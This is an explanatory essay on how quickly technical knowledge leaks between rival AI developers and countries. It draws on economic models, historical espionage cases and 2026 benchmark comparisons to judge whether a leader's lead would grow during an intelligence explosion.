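The targets come from *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 blog post in which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sets out ways for the US government to slow AI development. The group puts the American lead over China at about 4–8 months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It gives no calculation for either figure. It says catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using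 algorithms that Americans discovered. The 81% therefore expresses the group's judgement about leakage as a number and is not separate evidence that Chinese developers depend on American ones.

The result is also sensitive to the targets. With a 12-month catch-up time, the simple formula attributes 94% of the follower's progress to leakage if the lead is four months, 80% if it is six and 58% if it is eight. Across the group's range for the lead, the follower's own work therefore contributes between 6% and 42% of its progress. An earlier piece from the same group, the AI Futures Project's *why america wins*, forecast that China would be only 3–6 months behind.

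That earlier piece gives a reason to doubt the calibration. It supposes that the United States has five times as much computing power as China, and it puts the Chinese developer DeepSeek at barely 1% of the world's advanced computing power, against 5–10% for OpenAI. According to Gan, the calibrated follower's own research is only as productive as if it had 1.7% of the leader's computing power. If the follower instead had a tenth to a fifth of the leader's computing power and used it equally well, leakage in the same model would supply roughly 37–55% of its progress, and it would catch up in seven to nine months. A catch-up time of a year therefore looks too long unless Chinese developers get less research out of each chip or spend less of their computing power on research, which may well be the case.

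### What plugging leaks would buy

In Gan's model, halving the leakage rate when the leader stops lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months. If all leakage ended when the leader stopped, then with the same parameters the follower would still catch up after about 20 months through its own research, which keeps accelerating as its computing power grows.

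These figures understate what long-standing secrecy could achieve, because they leave the starting gap unchanged. A leader that had halved leakage years earlier would also be further ahead when it stopped. In the constant-speed version, halving δ doubles the resting gap and leaves u unchanged, so the catch-up time also doubles, for example from 12 months to 24. Security introduced just before a pause therefore protects a lead much less than long-standing security does.

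If both countries agree to pause, the gap between them stays fixed, but the time needed to close it shrinks. Computing power keeps growing, so a follower that secretly resumed would do its own research faster. In Gan's calibration, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. It would fall faster if the follower relied only on its own research, because leakage does not grow with computing power in this model. With less time to respond, each side has to spend more on monitoring the other. Under Gan's illustrative payoffs and costs, the agreement stops being worth that expense after about 19 months.

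### Do the models disagree about unlimited divergence?

The two models differ widely on the rate of leakage. Gan's 10.6% a month amounts to about 1.28 a year, so leakage alone would halve the gap in six and a half months. The fastest catch-up rate in Sytsma's range is 0.30 a year, which would halve the gap in 2.3 years. The two scales are similar enough to compare because Gan's index works like a logarithmic scale, with equal steps multiplying research productivity by equal factors. If Gan's rate is right, self-reinforcement would have to exceed 1.28 a year for λx to be positive.

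In Gan's fuller model, each extra unit of capability initially adds about 0.03 units a month to the leader's speed, well below the leakage rate of 0.106. This feedback overtakes leakage after about 12 of the 18 months, and by the end it is more than seven times as strong. The gap at which the constant-speed version settles is therefore a poor guide to the part of the race when most of the progress happens.

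With the published parameters, a race at full speed widens the capability gap from 0.06 to about 0.64 over 18 months. The leader's AI makes research 14% more productive than the follower's AI does at the start, and more than four times as productive by the end. Yet the calendar lag shrinks from six months to about five.

The gap stays finite only because Gan's calculations stop when the first country reaches 1 on the index. They assume that this country has then ended the contest, perhaps by using its AI to stop the other. If the leader's equation continued to apply beyond that point, the leader's capability would become infinite about five weeks later, and no fixed leakage rate could prevent the gap from becoming infinite too. Gan does not extend the model this way, and nothing supports its exponential feedback beyond the range for which he chose it. But because the model stops at 1, it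 cannot be evidence that leakage would limit a lead after AI has surpassed human scientists.

Sytsma and Gan mostly study different questions. Sytsma asks whether a lead in income grows over 20 years, and assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and does what its operators want. Gan asks how many months a leader can safely wait, and takes as given how fast computing power grows and how the follower behaves. In both models, the leader can pull away if self-reinforcement is strong enough.

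Each model also holds its diffusion parameter constant throughout a run. This favours the leader if diffusion would in fact speed up, and the follower if it would slow down. In Gan's model, the leader is advancing 28 times as fast at the end of the 18 months as at the start, and its rival still picks up 10.6% of the gap each month.

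## Would leaks speed up as AI research speeds up?

People still do much of the work of copying a rival's AI, so leakage rates estimated today reflect how long that work takes them. An intelligence explosion might speed up research far more than it speeds up the people doing the copying.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI enlarges the research workforce that builds the next AI. For example, in the 18-month scenario in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), better AI makes the leader's research ten times faster, and growing computing power multiplies that by 2.8. Gan keeps the leakage rate constant throughout, but whether a constant rate is realistic has been disputed since 2019.

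### Hoarding at 10 to 100 times the speed

Daniel Kokotajlo started the dispute in a 2019 post for AI Impacts. He granted Paul Christiano's view that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster and with many projects sharing in the progress. He argued that one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage, and put the chance at 30% or more. His later group, the AI Futures Project, supplied the targets for Gan's model.

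Kokotajlo's argument starts from military history. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress runs 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be worth as much as those 30 years, and if it runs 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be.

He used a toy model to explain how a project could get that far ahead without outpacing everyone else combined. Each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. It can use its own hoard and everything anyone has published. The project with the largest hoard therefore has the most ideas to work with, even though the other projects together discover more. Its lead grows because it adds to its hoard slightly faster than the next project.

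Leaks could give rivals everything a leader keeps secret, but Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to become only slightly more common than today. His reason was that people would still work in human institutions and use much the same internet. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. Kokotajlo was not confident whether new AI tools would make spying easier or harder. He also thought investors could fund a secretive leader for about five years, so it would not need to sell its best technology.

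In his illustrative scenario, spying, selling and leaks shrink a one-year lead to six months, but by then six months bring as much progress as 15–150 years at the pace of the Industrial Revolution. With a speed-up of 10 to 100 times, six months would bring only 5–50 years of such progress, and the lower part of that range is well short of the 30 years he thought necessary.

Even if the amount of spying stays the same, the number of ideas leaked may depend on what spies copy. A spy who copies one document a month gets about the same number of ideas however fast the leader works. But if the spy copies the leader's entire code base twice a year, each copy includes everything new since the last one, which is far more when research is fast. A constant δ resembles the second case, because leaks close a fixed share of the gap. If leaks instead delivered a fixed number of ideas a month, δ would fall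 as the gap grew.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in time

A few months later, Kokotajlo noticed a mistake that none of his critics had caught. He had treated a lead measured in hoarded ideas as if it were measured in years. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay the same number of years ahead.

He compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to two identical cars speeding up on the ramp to a motorway. If one enters three seconds before the other, the distance between them grows, but the first car stays three seconds ahead. If only 10% of the leader's new ideas are its own and 90% are public, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks a lot.

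Suppose the leader can use 1,000 ideas and the follower 900, and each gains about 100 a year, so the leader is 100 ideas, or one year, ahead. Now suppose all research becomes ten times faster. Over the next year, both projects gain 900 public ideas. The leader also discovers 100 of its own, while the follower discovers 90 because it has 10% fewer ideas to build on. The leader now has 2,000 ideas and the follower 1,890. The lead has grown from 100 ideas to 110, but the follower now needs only about 40 days to gain that many.

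The effect becomes larger as progress continues. Let L be the number of ideas the leader can use and s the share of its new ideas that it discovers itself. If both projects make discoveries in proportion to what they already know, and neither hoard leaks, the lead in ideas grows in proportion to L^s. If the leader's speed grows in step with L, its lead in time changes in proportion to L^(s−1). For a leader that starts one year ahead and whose stock of ideas and speed both grow a hundredfold, this gives:

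| Share of the leader's new ideas that are its own | Growth of the lead in ideas | Lead in time at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6-fold | 6 days |
| 30% | 4-fold | 2 weeks |
| 50% | 10-fold | 5 weeks |
| 100% | 100-fold | 1 year |

If each idea improves capability by the same percentage, the lead in ideas is the capability gap G, and the lead in time is the calendar lag. Kokotajlo's original argument depended on the calendar lag staying the same as research sped up. With the numbers above, keeping a three-year lead through a tenfold speed-up would mean increasing it from 300 ideas to 3,000. He judged that almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

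The lead in the worked case has not become less useful, however. At the old pace, 110 ideas would be 1.1 years of progress, slightly more than the leader had before. A follower 40 days behind could still be at a serious disadvantage if a great deal happens in 40 days. The correction removes the reason for thinking that a general speed-up would by itself turn an ordinary lead into an overwhelming one.

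Kokotajlo still expected that a single company could gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Its share could also rise during the takeoff. If the leading companies publish less as AI takes over their research, the leader will develop more of its new ideas itself, and its lead in time will shrink more slowly or not at all. The main question is then whether it can keep those ideas to itself, which can't be answered with the toy model because the model doesn't include leaks.

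### Davidson's objection to his own argument

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, reached the same question through economics. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) is about national output, but its argument also depends on a lead that grows as progress accelerates.

Countries that grow at the same steady percentage keep the same relative sizes. Davidson expects AI that can replace both mental and physical labour to change this, because a country could then use its output to make more labour, which would produce more output. An economy would grow faster as it got larger, so the largest economy would pull ahead.

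In one of his examples, the leader's economy is 50% larger than the follower's, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3%. Both then follow the same accelerating path and stay 14 years apart. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years amounts to seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the follower's and produces more than 99% of their combined output.

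This example has no leakage. Davidson's charts use an equation in which a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. Adding leakage at the rate δ gives

dG/dt = g(1 − e^(−G)) − δG

where g is the leader's growth rate and G is the logarithm of the ratio between the two economies. With δ fixed at 10% a year, a 50% lead shrinks as long as the leader grows by less than about 12% a year and widens once it grows faster. When the leader's output doubles every two years, δ would have to be about 28% a year just to stop such a lead from widening. A fixed leakage rate can therefore hold a lead in check today and fail completely later, because feedback in this equation strengthens with growth itself.

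Davidson thought that a country or bloc with more than half of world output could overcome objections about trade, dependence on foreign suppliers and the precedent it would set for its own members. He found the objection about copying much harder to dismiss. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, an earlier model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph of how performance rose with computing power, and that graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers can also distil a model they rent, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

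He also expected the leader's own companies to spread its technology. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by working with them. In one of his examples, American AI systems teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that make the country richer. A single leading company could more easily refuse deals that help its rivals.

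Davidson concluded that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. It might make that effort after a coup by a small power-seeking group, or if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports to AI itself. He was more uncertain about this than about any other part of the essay, and said he did not know how quickly technology would spread once AI could do most work. R1 and o1 are weak evidence on that question, because the rivals had fairly similar AI and both used human engineers.

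### Human copiers or AI copiers?

Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. He argued that leaks, spying and imitation happen at a human pace. If China were advancing 100 times faster than normal, American engineers would still take about as long as they do now to take apart a new Chinese product, work out how its makers built it and produce their own. He concluded that, for practical purposes, leakage "might as well not be happening."

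Taken literally, this means the delay is fixed, so the capability gap grows as the leader speeds up. If copying takes six months and the leader is advancing 100 times faster than before, the follower is behind by 50 years of progress at the old pace.

Kokotajlo expected some leaks to stop because, as Bostrom had noted, a leader made up of AIs has no human insiders for a rival to recruit. He thought it would be easier for a developer to prevent leaks by its AIs than to prevent leaks by a whole industry of people, though this would be less certain if the AIs had goals of their own. He also expected rivals to find it harder to hack a developer with much better AI than theirs.

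Secrets leak today in large part because of those human insiders. In *why america wins*, the AI Futures Project describes companies hiring away their competitors' top researchers and questioning them about technical secrets. Very strict security would also slow the leader, because many researchers would quit if their employer isolated them on a military base and banned their phones. The group therefore expected some leakage to continue through 2027–28, the period it forecast would be crucial. Kokotajlo's point applies once the leader no longer needs human researchers.

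Davidson replied that faster growth would speed up imitation as well. Goods would travel between countries faster, and companies would adopt new products sooner. He saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than copying, since copiers start with clues, such as a product to take apart or a public demonstration. He agreed that there would be less spying and hacking, but guessed that these account for only a small part of the spread of technology, and that selling products and publishing results probably matter more.

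The two then realised they had been imagining different followers. Kokotajlo had pictured a leader with superintelligent AI and followers who relied on human engineers, while Davidson had assumed that both sides had very capable AI. Kokotajlo accepted that if Germany, France and Brazil each had its own workforce of such AIs, technology might spread almost 100 times faster. Davidson said he had in mind a world in which China was six months behind the United States and Europe used AI from both.

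That left the question of how much worse a follower's AI would be if the follower were six months behind. Kokotajlo answered using AI 2027, an intelligence-explosion scenario he co-wrote. In that scenario, when the leader's AI makes algorithmic research 100 times faster, a project six months behind still lacks AI as good as the best human researchers. Judging the scenario's figures by eye, he thought the leader would stay roughly 100 times faster than such a follower later on. A project only three months behind might copy a product in a month or two, but the product would probably be obsolete by then.

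Davidson estimated that six months in such a scenario would mean a millionfold difference in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. He compared this to having 1,000 times as many researchers, each much smarter and thinking four times as fast. He therefore agreed that Germany, using Chinese AI, might well copy too slowly to catch up.

This agreement depends on a very fast takeoff, and Kokotajlo called AI 2027 his "extremely unconfident best guess". At the end of Gan's 18-month scenario, six-month-old AI makes research only about a fifth as productive as the leader's latest AI does. A follower six months behind might still copy at a useful speed.

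Davidson and Kokotajlo still disagreed about what would happen next. Davidson expected AI software to approach its limits eventually. Followers could then obtain similar AI and copy the leader's physical technology while the world spent years building robots and factories. Kokotajlo expected the industrial boom to overlap with the software boom, so a leader six months ahead could dominate industry, or sabotage its rivals, before they caught up. Davidson still found it plausible that the United States would outgrow the rest of the world, but thought it less certain and more complicated than Kokotajlo did.

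A follower might be able to buy the AI it uses for copying instead of building it. Davidson suggested that if two American developers were closely matched, competition could lead them to sell their AI to German companies, even for copying American technology. A single dominant developer that had invented the technology being copied would have good reason to refuse.

The same doubt applies to AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a temporary lead could become durable because AI can help make smarter AI. In *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes*, Whitfill finds this far from obvious. If OpenAI used each model to build the next and then released the latest one, a rival could build on that model without having paid for the earlier ones. But if OpenAI kept its best model for internal use, the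 rival would have to work with an older or weaker one.

### How fast would leaks have to become?

In the simple gap law, suppose that research becomes m times faster, so that d and r are both multiplied by m, while the leakage rate is multiplied by k. The gap then settles at

d/((k/m)δ − r)

as long as k/m is greater than r/δ, and otherwise grows without limit. Only the ratio k/m matters to the resting gap. With the earlier illustrative values of d = 1, r = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, the gap settles at 5 if leakage speeds up as much as research. If research becomes 100 times faster and leakage 80 times faster, the gap settles at 10. If leakage becomes only 60 times faster, the gap never settles.

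A few steps that still run at human speed could therefore be enough to let the leader escape. Suppose copying an advance takes ten months today, including one month spent waiting for a product launch, hiring someone or negotiating a contract. If AI does the other nine months of work 100 times faster, the whole process takes about 33 days, which is only about nine times faster than before. For the process to become more than 60 times faster, it could include no more than about two days of human delay. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly cautions that people and institutions may not respond to advanced AI any faster as AI progress speeds up.

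The leader faces human delays too, though. If its research is 100 times faster, it must have removed nearly all of them, and a follower with equally good AI could probably do the same. The follower would still face delays outside its control, such as waiting for the leader to release a product.

Copying might even speed up more than invention. The AI Futures Project estimated that multiplying the research workforce by 1,000, with every AI researcher as good as the best humans, would make progress only 25 times faster, because experiments need computing power. A follower that knows which ideas worked can skip many of the failed experiments, so the same workforce might speed up its copying by more than 25 times. But the follower would still need AI of that quality and enough chips to run it.

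Gan's model gives a sense of how much this matters. The table keeps the published starting values and changes only how the leakage rate develops during the 18 months of full-speed research:

| Leakage rate | Final capability gap | Final calendar lag | Research productivity of the leader's AI relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10.6% a month | 0.64 | about 5 months | 4.4 times |
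| Rises in step with the leader's research speed | 0.10 | 10 days | 1.3 times |
| Rises in step with the speed of the follower's own research | 0.12 | 12 days | 1.3 times |

Whether copying speeds up with the leader's research or with the follower's own matters mainly if the follower falls far behind. If copying speeds up only as much as the follower's own research, and the gap somehow exceeds about 1, the follower copies too slowly and the gap keeps widening. In Gan's scenario, a gap of 1 would mean the leader's AI surpasses human scientists in every field while the follower has only just automated coding.

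The timing of leaks therefore matters as well as their number. Early leaks help keep a follower's AI good enough to continue copying. If the same share of the leader's secrets leaks after the gap has passed the tipping point, the follower may no longer be able to use them fast enough, unless the leader's AI itself leaks.

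## How fast did technical secrets spread in earlier industries?

Economists have measured how well firms and governments copied each other's technology long before AI. The studies cover three quantities: how soon a rival hears of an advance, how soon it can reproduce the advance, and how much of the gap it closes by doing so. A rival might hear of a new manufacturing process within months, need two years to get it working, and still have higher costs than the inventor. The leakage rate δ measures only how fast the gap closes, so δ may be far below 100% a year even if most secrets get out within a year.

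### How soon rivals heard, and how soon they could copy

*How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), by the economist Edwin Mansfield, used data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally learned within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. They generally knew in detail what a new product or process was, and how it worked, within about a year. These figures are rough because firms can't directly observe what their rivals know.

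Reproducing an innovation usually took longer. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed companies in about 130 industries and asked how long it would take to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to have a significant impact on the market. The table shows how many of 129 industries gave a median answer in each range, for innovations without a patent:

| Unpatented innovation | Within a year | 1 to 3 years | Over 3 years, or never in time |
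|---|---|---|---|
| Typical product | 85 | 39 | 5 |
| Typical process | 74 | 47 | 8 |
| Major product | 25 | 89 | 15 |
| Major process | 22 | 84 | 23 |

Processes resemble an AI developer's internal research methods more closely than products do, because customers never get a copy to take apart. On a seven-point scale, the companies rated taking a product apart at 4.8 as a way to learn about rivals' products and 4.1 as a way to learn about their processes. Yet processes took only slightly longer to copy, so other ways of learning must have largely compensated. Companies gave their own research the highest rating, which fits Cohen and Levinthal's account of absorptive capacity, in which a company's own research helps it learn from others.

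Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reviews an earlier project that relied less on opinion. Mansfield and several colleagues studied 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery, 34 of which already had imitators. On average, legal imitation took 70% as long as the original innovation and cost 65% as much. But for about half the products, the imitator needed either less than 40% of the innovator's time or more time than the innovator. For one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, often because the innovator had know-how that its patents did not disclose.

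On these figures, an early leak about what the leader is working on can be worth more to a rival than a complete description of the finished product. Suppose a product takes three years to develop. If a rival starts copying it a year after launch and needs 70% of the original time, the copy takes another 2.1 years and reaches the market about three years behind. If the rival instead hears of the project 18 months after the decision to start it and begins its own version at once, it will be only 18 months behind, even if it learns nothing more and needs the full three years.

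Openly published knowledge also took time to spread. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to measure how long knowledge took to pass from one company to another. The typical lag was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. These lags include the time the second company spent doing and publishing its own research, so it may have heard of the first company's work much earlier.

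### Turning copying times into a yearly rate

Mansfield also reports that rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products in the sample within four years. To turn this into a leakage rate, suppose that the leader's advantage consists of many equally valuable innovations, that each has the same chance of being copied in any year, and that a copy is as good as the original. If the rate is h, the share still uncopied after four years is e^(−4h). Setting this equal to 0.4 gives

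h = −ln(0.4)/4 ≈ 0.23 a year

At that rate, half of the advantage would leak away in three years. Three years is within Sytsma's range for catch-up, but the rate is less than a fifth of Gan's.

The assumptions overstate the follower's speed in one important respect, because Mansfield counted a product as imitated once any firm had copied it, and a particular follower would usually take longer than the fastest one. On the other hand, the sample covers only legal imitation of patented products. The constant rate is also unrealistic, because hardly anyone can copy a product in its first few months. If nobody could copy anything in the first year, the rate after that would need to be about 0.31 to reach the same 60%.

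### Soviet spies and the atomic bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known case of a rival learning of an advance very early but taking years to reproduce it. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Soviet spies learned of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, before the FBI knew it existed. *Oscar Seborer*, an article on the spies at the Los Alamos laboratory, names Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass among those who passed on its secrets during the war. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

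The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cites estimates that Western scientists who spied for ideological reasons saved the Soviet Union about two years in developing an atomic bomb. If so, without these spies the Soviet Union would have had the bomb about six years after Hiroshima instead of four.

Forecasts from the time seem to support this. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that the physicist Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that a Soviet bomb might take six years. In 1946 Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years for several countries, including Russia. Both forecasts pointed to 1951, two years after the actual test. But they may have been wrong for reasons unrelated to spying, such as underestimating Soviet scientists or the resources Stalin would commit. Other physicists expected an even longer wait, and using their forecasts as the baseline would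 make the spies look more valuable.

Any estimate of the time saved also depends on what was holding the Soviet programme back. Bethe and Seitz listed access to uranium as a requirement, along with scientific talent and technological ability. If the main limits were the supply of uranium and the building of plants to process it, a finished design would have saved little time, because the designers would have had to wait for the material anyway. The spies would have saved much more time if the hard part was choosing among many possible designs. The two-year figure remains a judgement because nobody can observe how the programme would have gone without the spies.

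### What chip makers learned from one another

A follower that can reproduce a product may still make it at a higher cost, because manufacturers improve with practice. Early in a memory chip's production, up to 90% of a factory's output could be defective, and experience could bring that below 10%. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, estimated how much of this experience passed between rivals, using 32 firms' quarterly shipments of seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992.

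In their model, costs depend on a firm's experience with a given generation of chip:

experience = own past output + s × other firms' past output

They estimated s at about 0.3, so a firm learned roughly three times as much from making an extra chip itself as from a rival making one. Each doubling of experience cut the cost of a chip by about 20%.

Spillovers this size can remove most of a leader's cost advantage. Suppose the industry has made 100 million chips, of which the leader made 25 million and the follower 5 million. Without spillovers, the leader's costs would be 40% lower than the follower's. With s at 0.3, the leader's experience is 25 + 0.3 × 75 = 47.5 and the follower's is 5 + 0.3 × 95 = 33.5, so the leader's costs are only 11% lower. On a log scale, the spillovers close nearly four-fifths of the cost gap. The follower gains so much because the rest of the industry has made 19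 times as many chips as the follower.

Firms learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones, and Japanese firms learned no faster than others. Irwin and Klenow could not tell how the knowledge spread. Engineers may have changed jobs or swapped tips. Firms may also have traded knowledge deliberately, in which case some of these spillovers were not leaks.

They also had no data on costs, so they inferred them from prices, market shares and an assumption about how strongly demand responds to price. If demand is assumed to respond less, s falls to about 0.2, and the leader's advantage in the example rises to 15%. The formula credits a firm with its rivals' experience without any delay, so it measures how much of the gap closes, not how fast. It also treats a newcomer that has never made a chip as if it had the experience of making 30 million, which is hard to believe.

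### What East Germany gained from stealing

Espionage is usually too secret to measure, but a database from East Germany's foreign intelligence service survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. It lists 189,725 pieces of information that the service received between 1970 and 1989. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) used these records to test whether East German industries that received more stolen information gained on their West German counterparts in total factor productivity, the measure that Benhabib and Spiegel used for countries.

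East Germany suits such a test because trade, foreign investment and migration, which normally spread technology too, were largely absent. According to an earlier draft, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), the economists assigned each item to industries by its keywords and accounted for each side's own research. Because spies might have concentrated on industries that were about to grow anyway, the economists repeated the analysis using only informants who were already active at the start, and again using the sudden loss of particular informants. Both gave somewhat larger effects. The stolen information had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other developed countries, as one would expect if only East Germany benefited from it.

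According to the published paper, East German productivity relative to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. The estimate in the draft was only 2–3%, based on an average productivity gap of 189% in 1989 that would have been 6.3 percentage points wider without espionage. Spying helped in both versions, but the estimated size of the benefit depends on the method.

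Even the larger figure implies a low rate of leakage. Lowering productivity by 13.3% would widen the logarithmic gap, G, by 0.143, or about 0.007 a year over the 20 years. If a gap of 189% means that the West was 2.89 times as productive, G was about 1.06 in 1989. Assuming that the gap stayed about that wide and that stolen knowledge kept its value, espionage closed about 0.7% of the gap a year. If the benefit of each theft instead faded by 10% a year, espionage closed about 1.6% of the gap a year.

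Both are far smaller than the 23% a year from Mansfield's sample, but Mansfield recorded whether anyone had copied a particular product, while the German figure covers the productivity of whole industries. That productivity also depended on management, central planning and access to Western equipment, which stolen documents could do little to change.

The gains came mainly from a small number of high-quality items, so the volume of stolen material is a poor guide to its value. The gains were also larger in industries that were already close to the West German level. This is more consistent with the idea that followers need skill to use what they steal than with the Nelson–Phelps model, in which the followers furthest behind gain most from copying.

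Espionage also displaced some of the East's own research. Industries that received more stolen information went on to file fewer patents, according to the draft. In an article reposted by OODA Loop, Meyersson calls espionage a way to keep up but "not a strategy to become a world leader". The historian Kristie Macrakis goes further and thinks the programme ultimately failed, because the secrecy that spying required was bad for science. Macrakis says the approach had early successes, such as copying IBM's leading mainframe of the 1960s, but stopped working when East Germany tried to make advanced memory chips.

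Glitz and Meyersson consider the programme a success, and electronics was one of the industries where they found it most useful. Even so, West German electronics was still several times as productive as East German electronics in 1989. According to the draft, the productivity gap was 416% that year and would have been 562% without spying.

### What carries over to AI

Much of the delay in these cases came from setting up production. Mansfield's imitation times ran until the copy went on sale, so they included the time spent on pilot plants, new equipment and starting production. An AI developer with enough chips can try a better training method as soon as it learns of it, without building a factory. The rate of 0.23 a year is therefore probably too low for algorithms. It may be a better guide for a follower that has to make its own chips, which would have to master the same kind of production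 as the memory-chip makers did.

Tacit know-how, the skill that people have not written down, is likely to matter in AI as well. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) observes that much of what engineers need to know is too specialised to publish and that the people most likely to know it often work for competitors, so engineers have a strong incentive to ask them. In the survey by Levin and colleagues, companies on average rated such conversations the least effective way to learn about a rival's technology, but in some industries conversations and hiring were among the most effective.

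Training a large model probably involves a good deal of this kind of knowledge, including which promising ideas failed and why. If AI systems take over the research, more of it may be in experiment logs and model weights, which a thief could copy all at once.

A memory-chip maker that fell behind in one generation of chips could start the next almost level with the leaders. Experience with one generation gave a substantial advantage in making the next in only two of the seven cases that Irwin and Klenow tested. When the industry moved from 16K to 64K chips, seven firms entered the market successfully without earlier experience, while five others left it. If each generation of AI helps to build the next, which is the assumption behind the feedback rate r, a follower in AI has no such fresh start and might not keep up even if it copies as fast as the chip makers did.

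## How fast do advances spread between AI developers now?

Judging by public test scores, AI developers follow one another much more closely than the companies in those older studies did. In 2026 the best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones, whereas most industries in the survey by Levin and colleagues needed more than a year to copy a major innovation. But a short lag does not prove that knowledge leaks quickly, because a follower can stay a few months behind by copying the leader, by doing good research of its own, or both.

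### Measuring the lag

Most measurements cover one of two groups of followers, Chinese developers or developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The groups overlap because most Chinese developers publish their weights, as Luong (2026) notes in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models overall from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It combines scores on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one index. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the last date on which no model had been clearly better. This method favors open models, because one counts as level with an older model if it scores higher in just 5% of resampled versions of the data. If the open model's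 score has to be higher outright, the average lag is six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI runs the models itself, keeps some of its tests private, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. V4 came out level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 looked level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, so it could not have picked the ones that made V4 look worst. DeepSeek was more modest in the text of its technical paper, which put V4 about three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

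The next leading Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released with open weights in June, did better. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), it matched an American model from six months earlier overall and one from four months earlier on hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute found that it lagged by four to seven months on hacking, compared with six to ten for earlier open-weight models. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking. The testers used different tests, so these figures don't show whether the lag grew over the summer.

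All these estimates rely on models that outsiders can test. As Epoch AI points out, the leading developers do not always release their most capable models, so their real lead is probably longer. Suppose a leader uses a new model internally for four months before releasing it, while a follower releases its own after one month. The lag is then three months longer than the gap between the release dates. The hidden part of the lead matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion, because the leader can use unreleased models to do AI research.

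### Small differences in scores, large differences in ability

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put the American lead in performance at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. Figures like these depend heavily on which tests go into the average. CAISI measured the following scores for GLM-5.2 and for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released two months before it:

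| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition maths) | 98.6% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (school competition maths) | 95.5% | 96.4% |
| SMT 2025 (school competition maths) | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7% | 78.0% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 70.5% |
| ExploitBench (attacks on browser software) | 21.4% | 40.7% |

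The average difference is about one percentage point on the three maths tests and about 29 on the other three. Both models now answer nearly all the maths questions correctly, so their scores on those tests no longer show which is better. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues proved that such differences can vanish even while the underlying gap grows. A falling percentage is therefore compatible with the view of Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief scientist, that the gap may be widening.

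The calendar lag avoids this problem but can hide a sudden jump by the leader. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index on which GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, matching an American model from 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then only days old, scored 60. Such a jump widens the capability gap at once, but the calendar lag grows by only one day per day and becomes long only if followers take a long time to match the new model.

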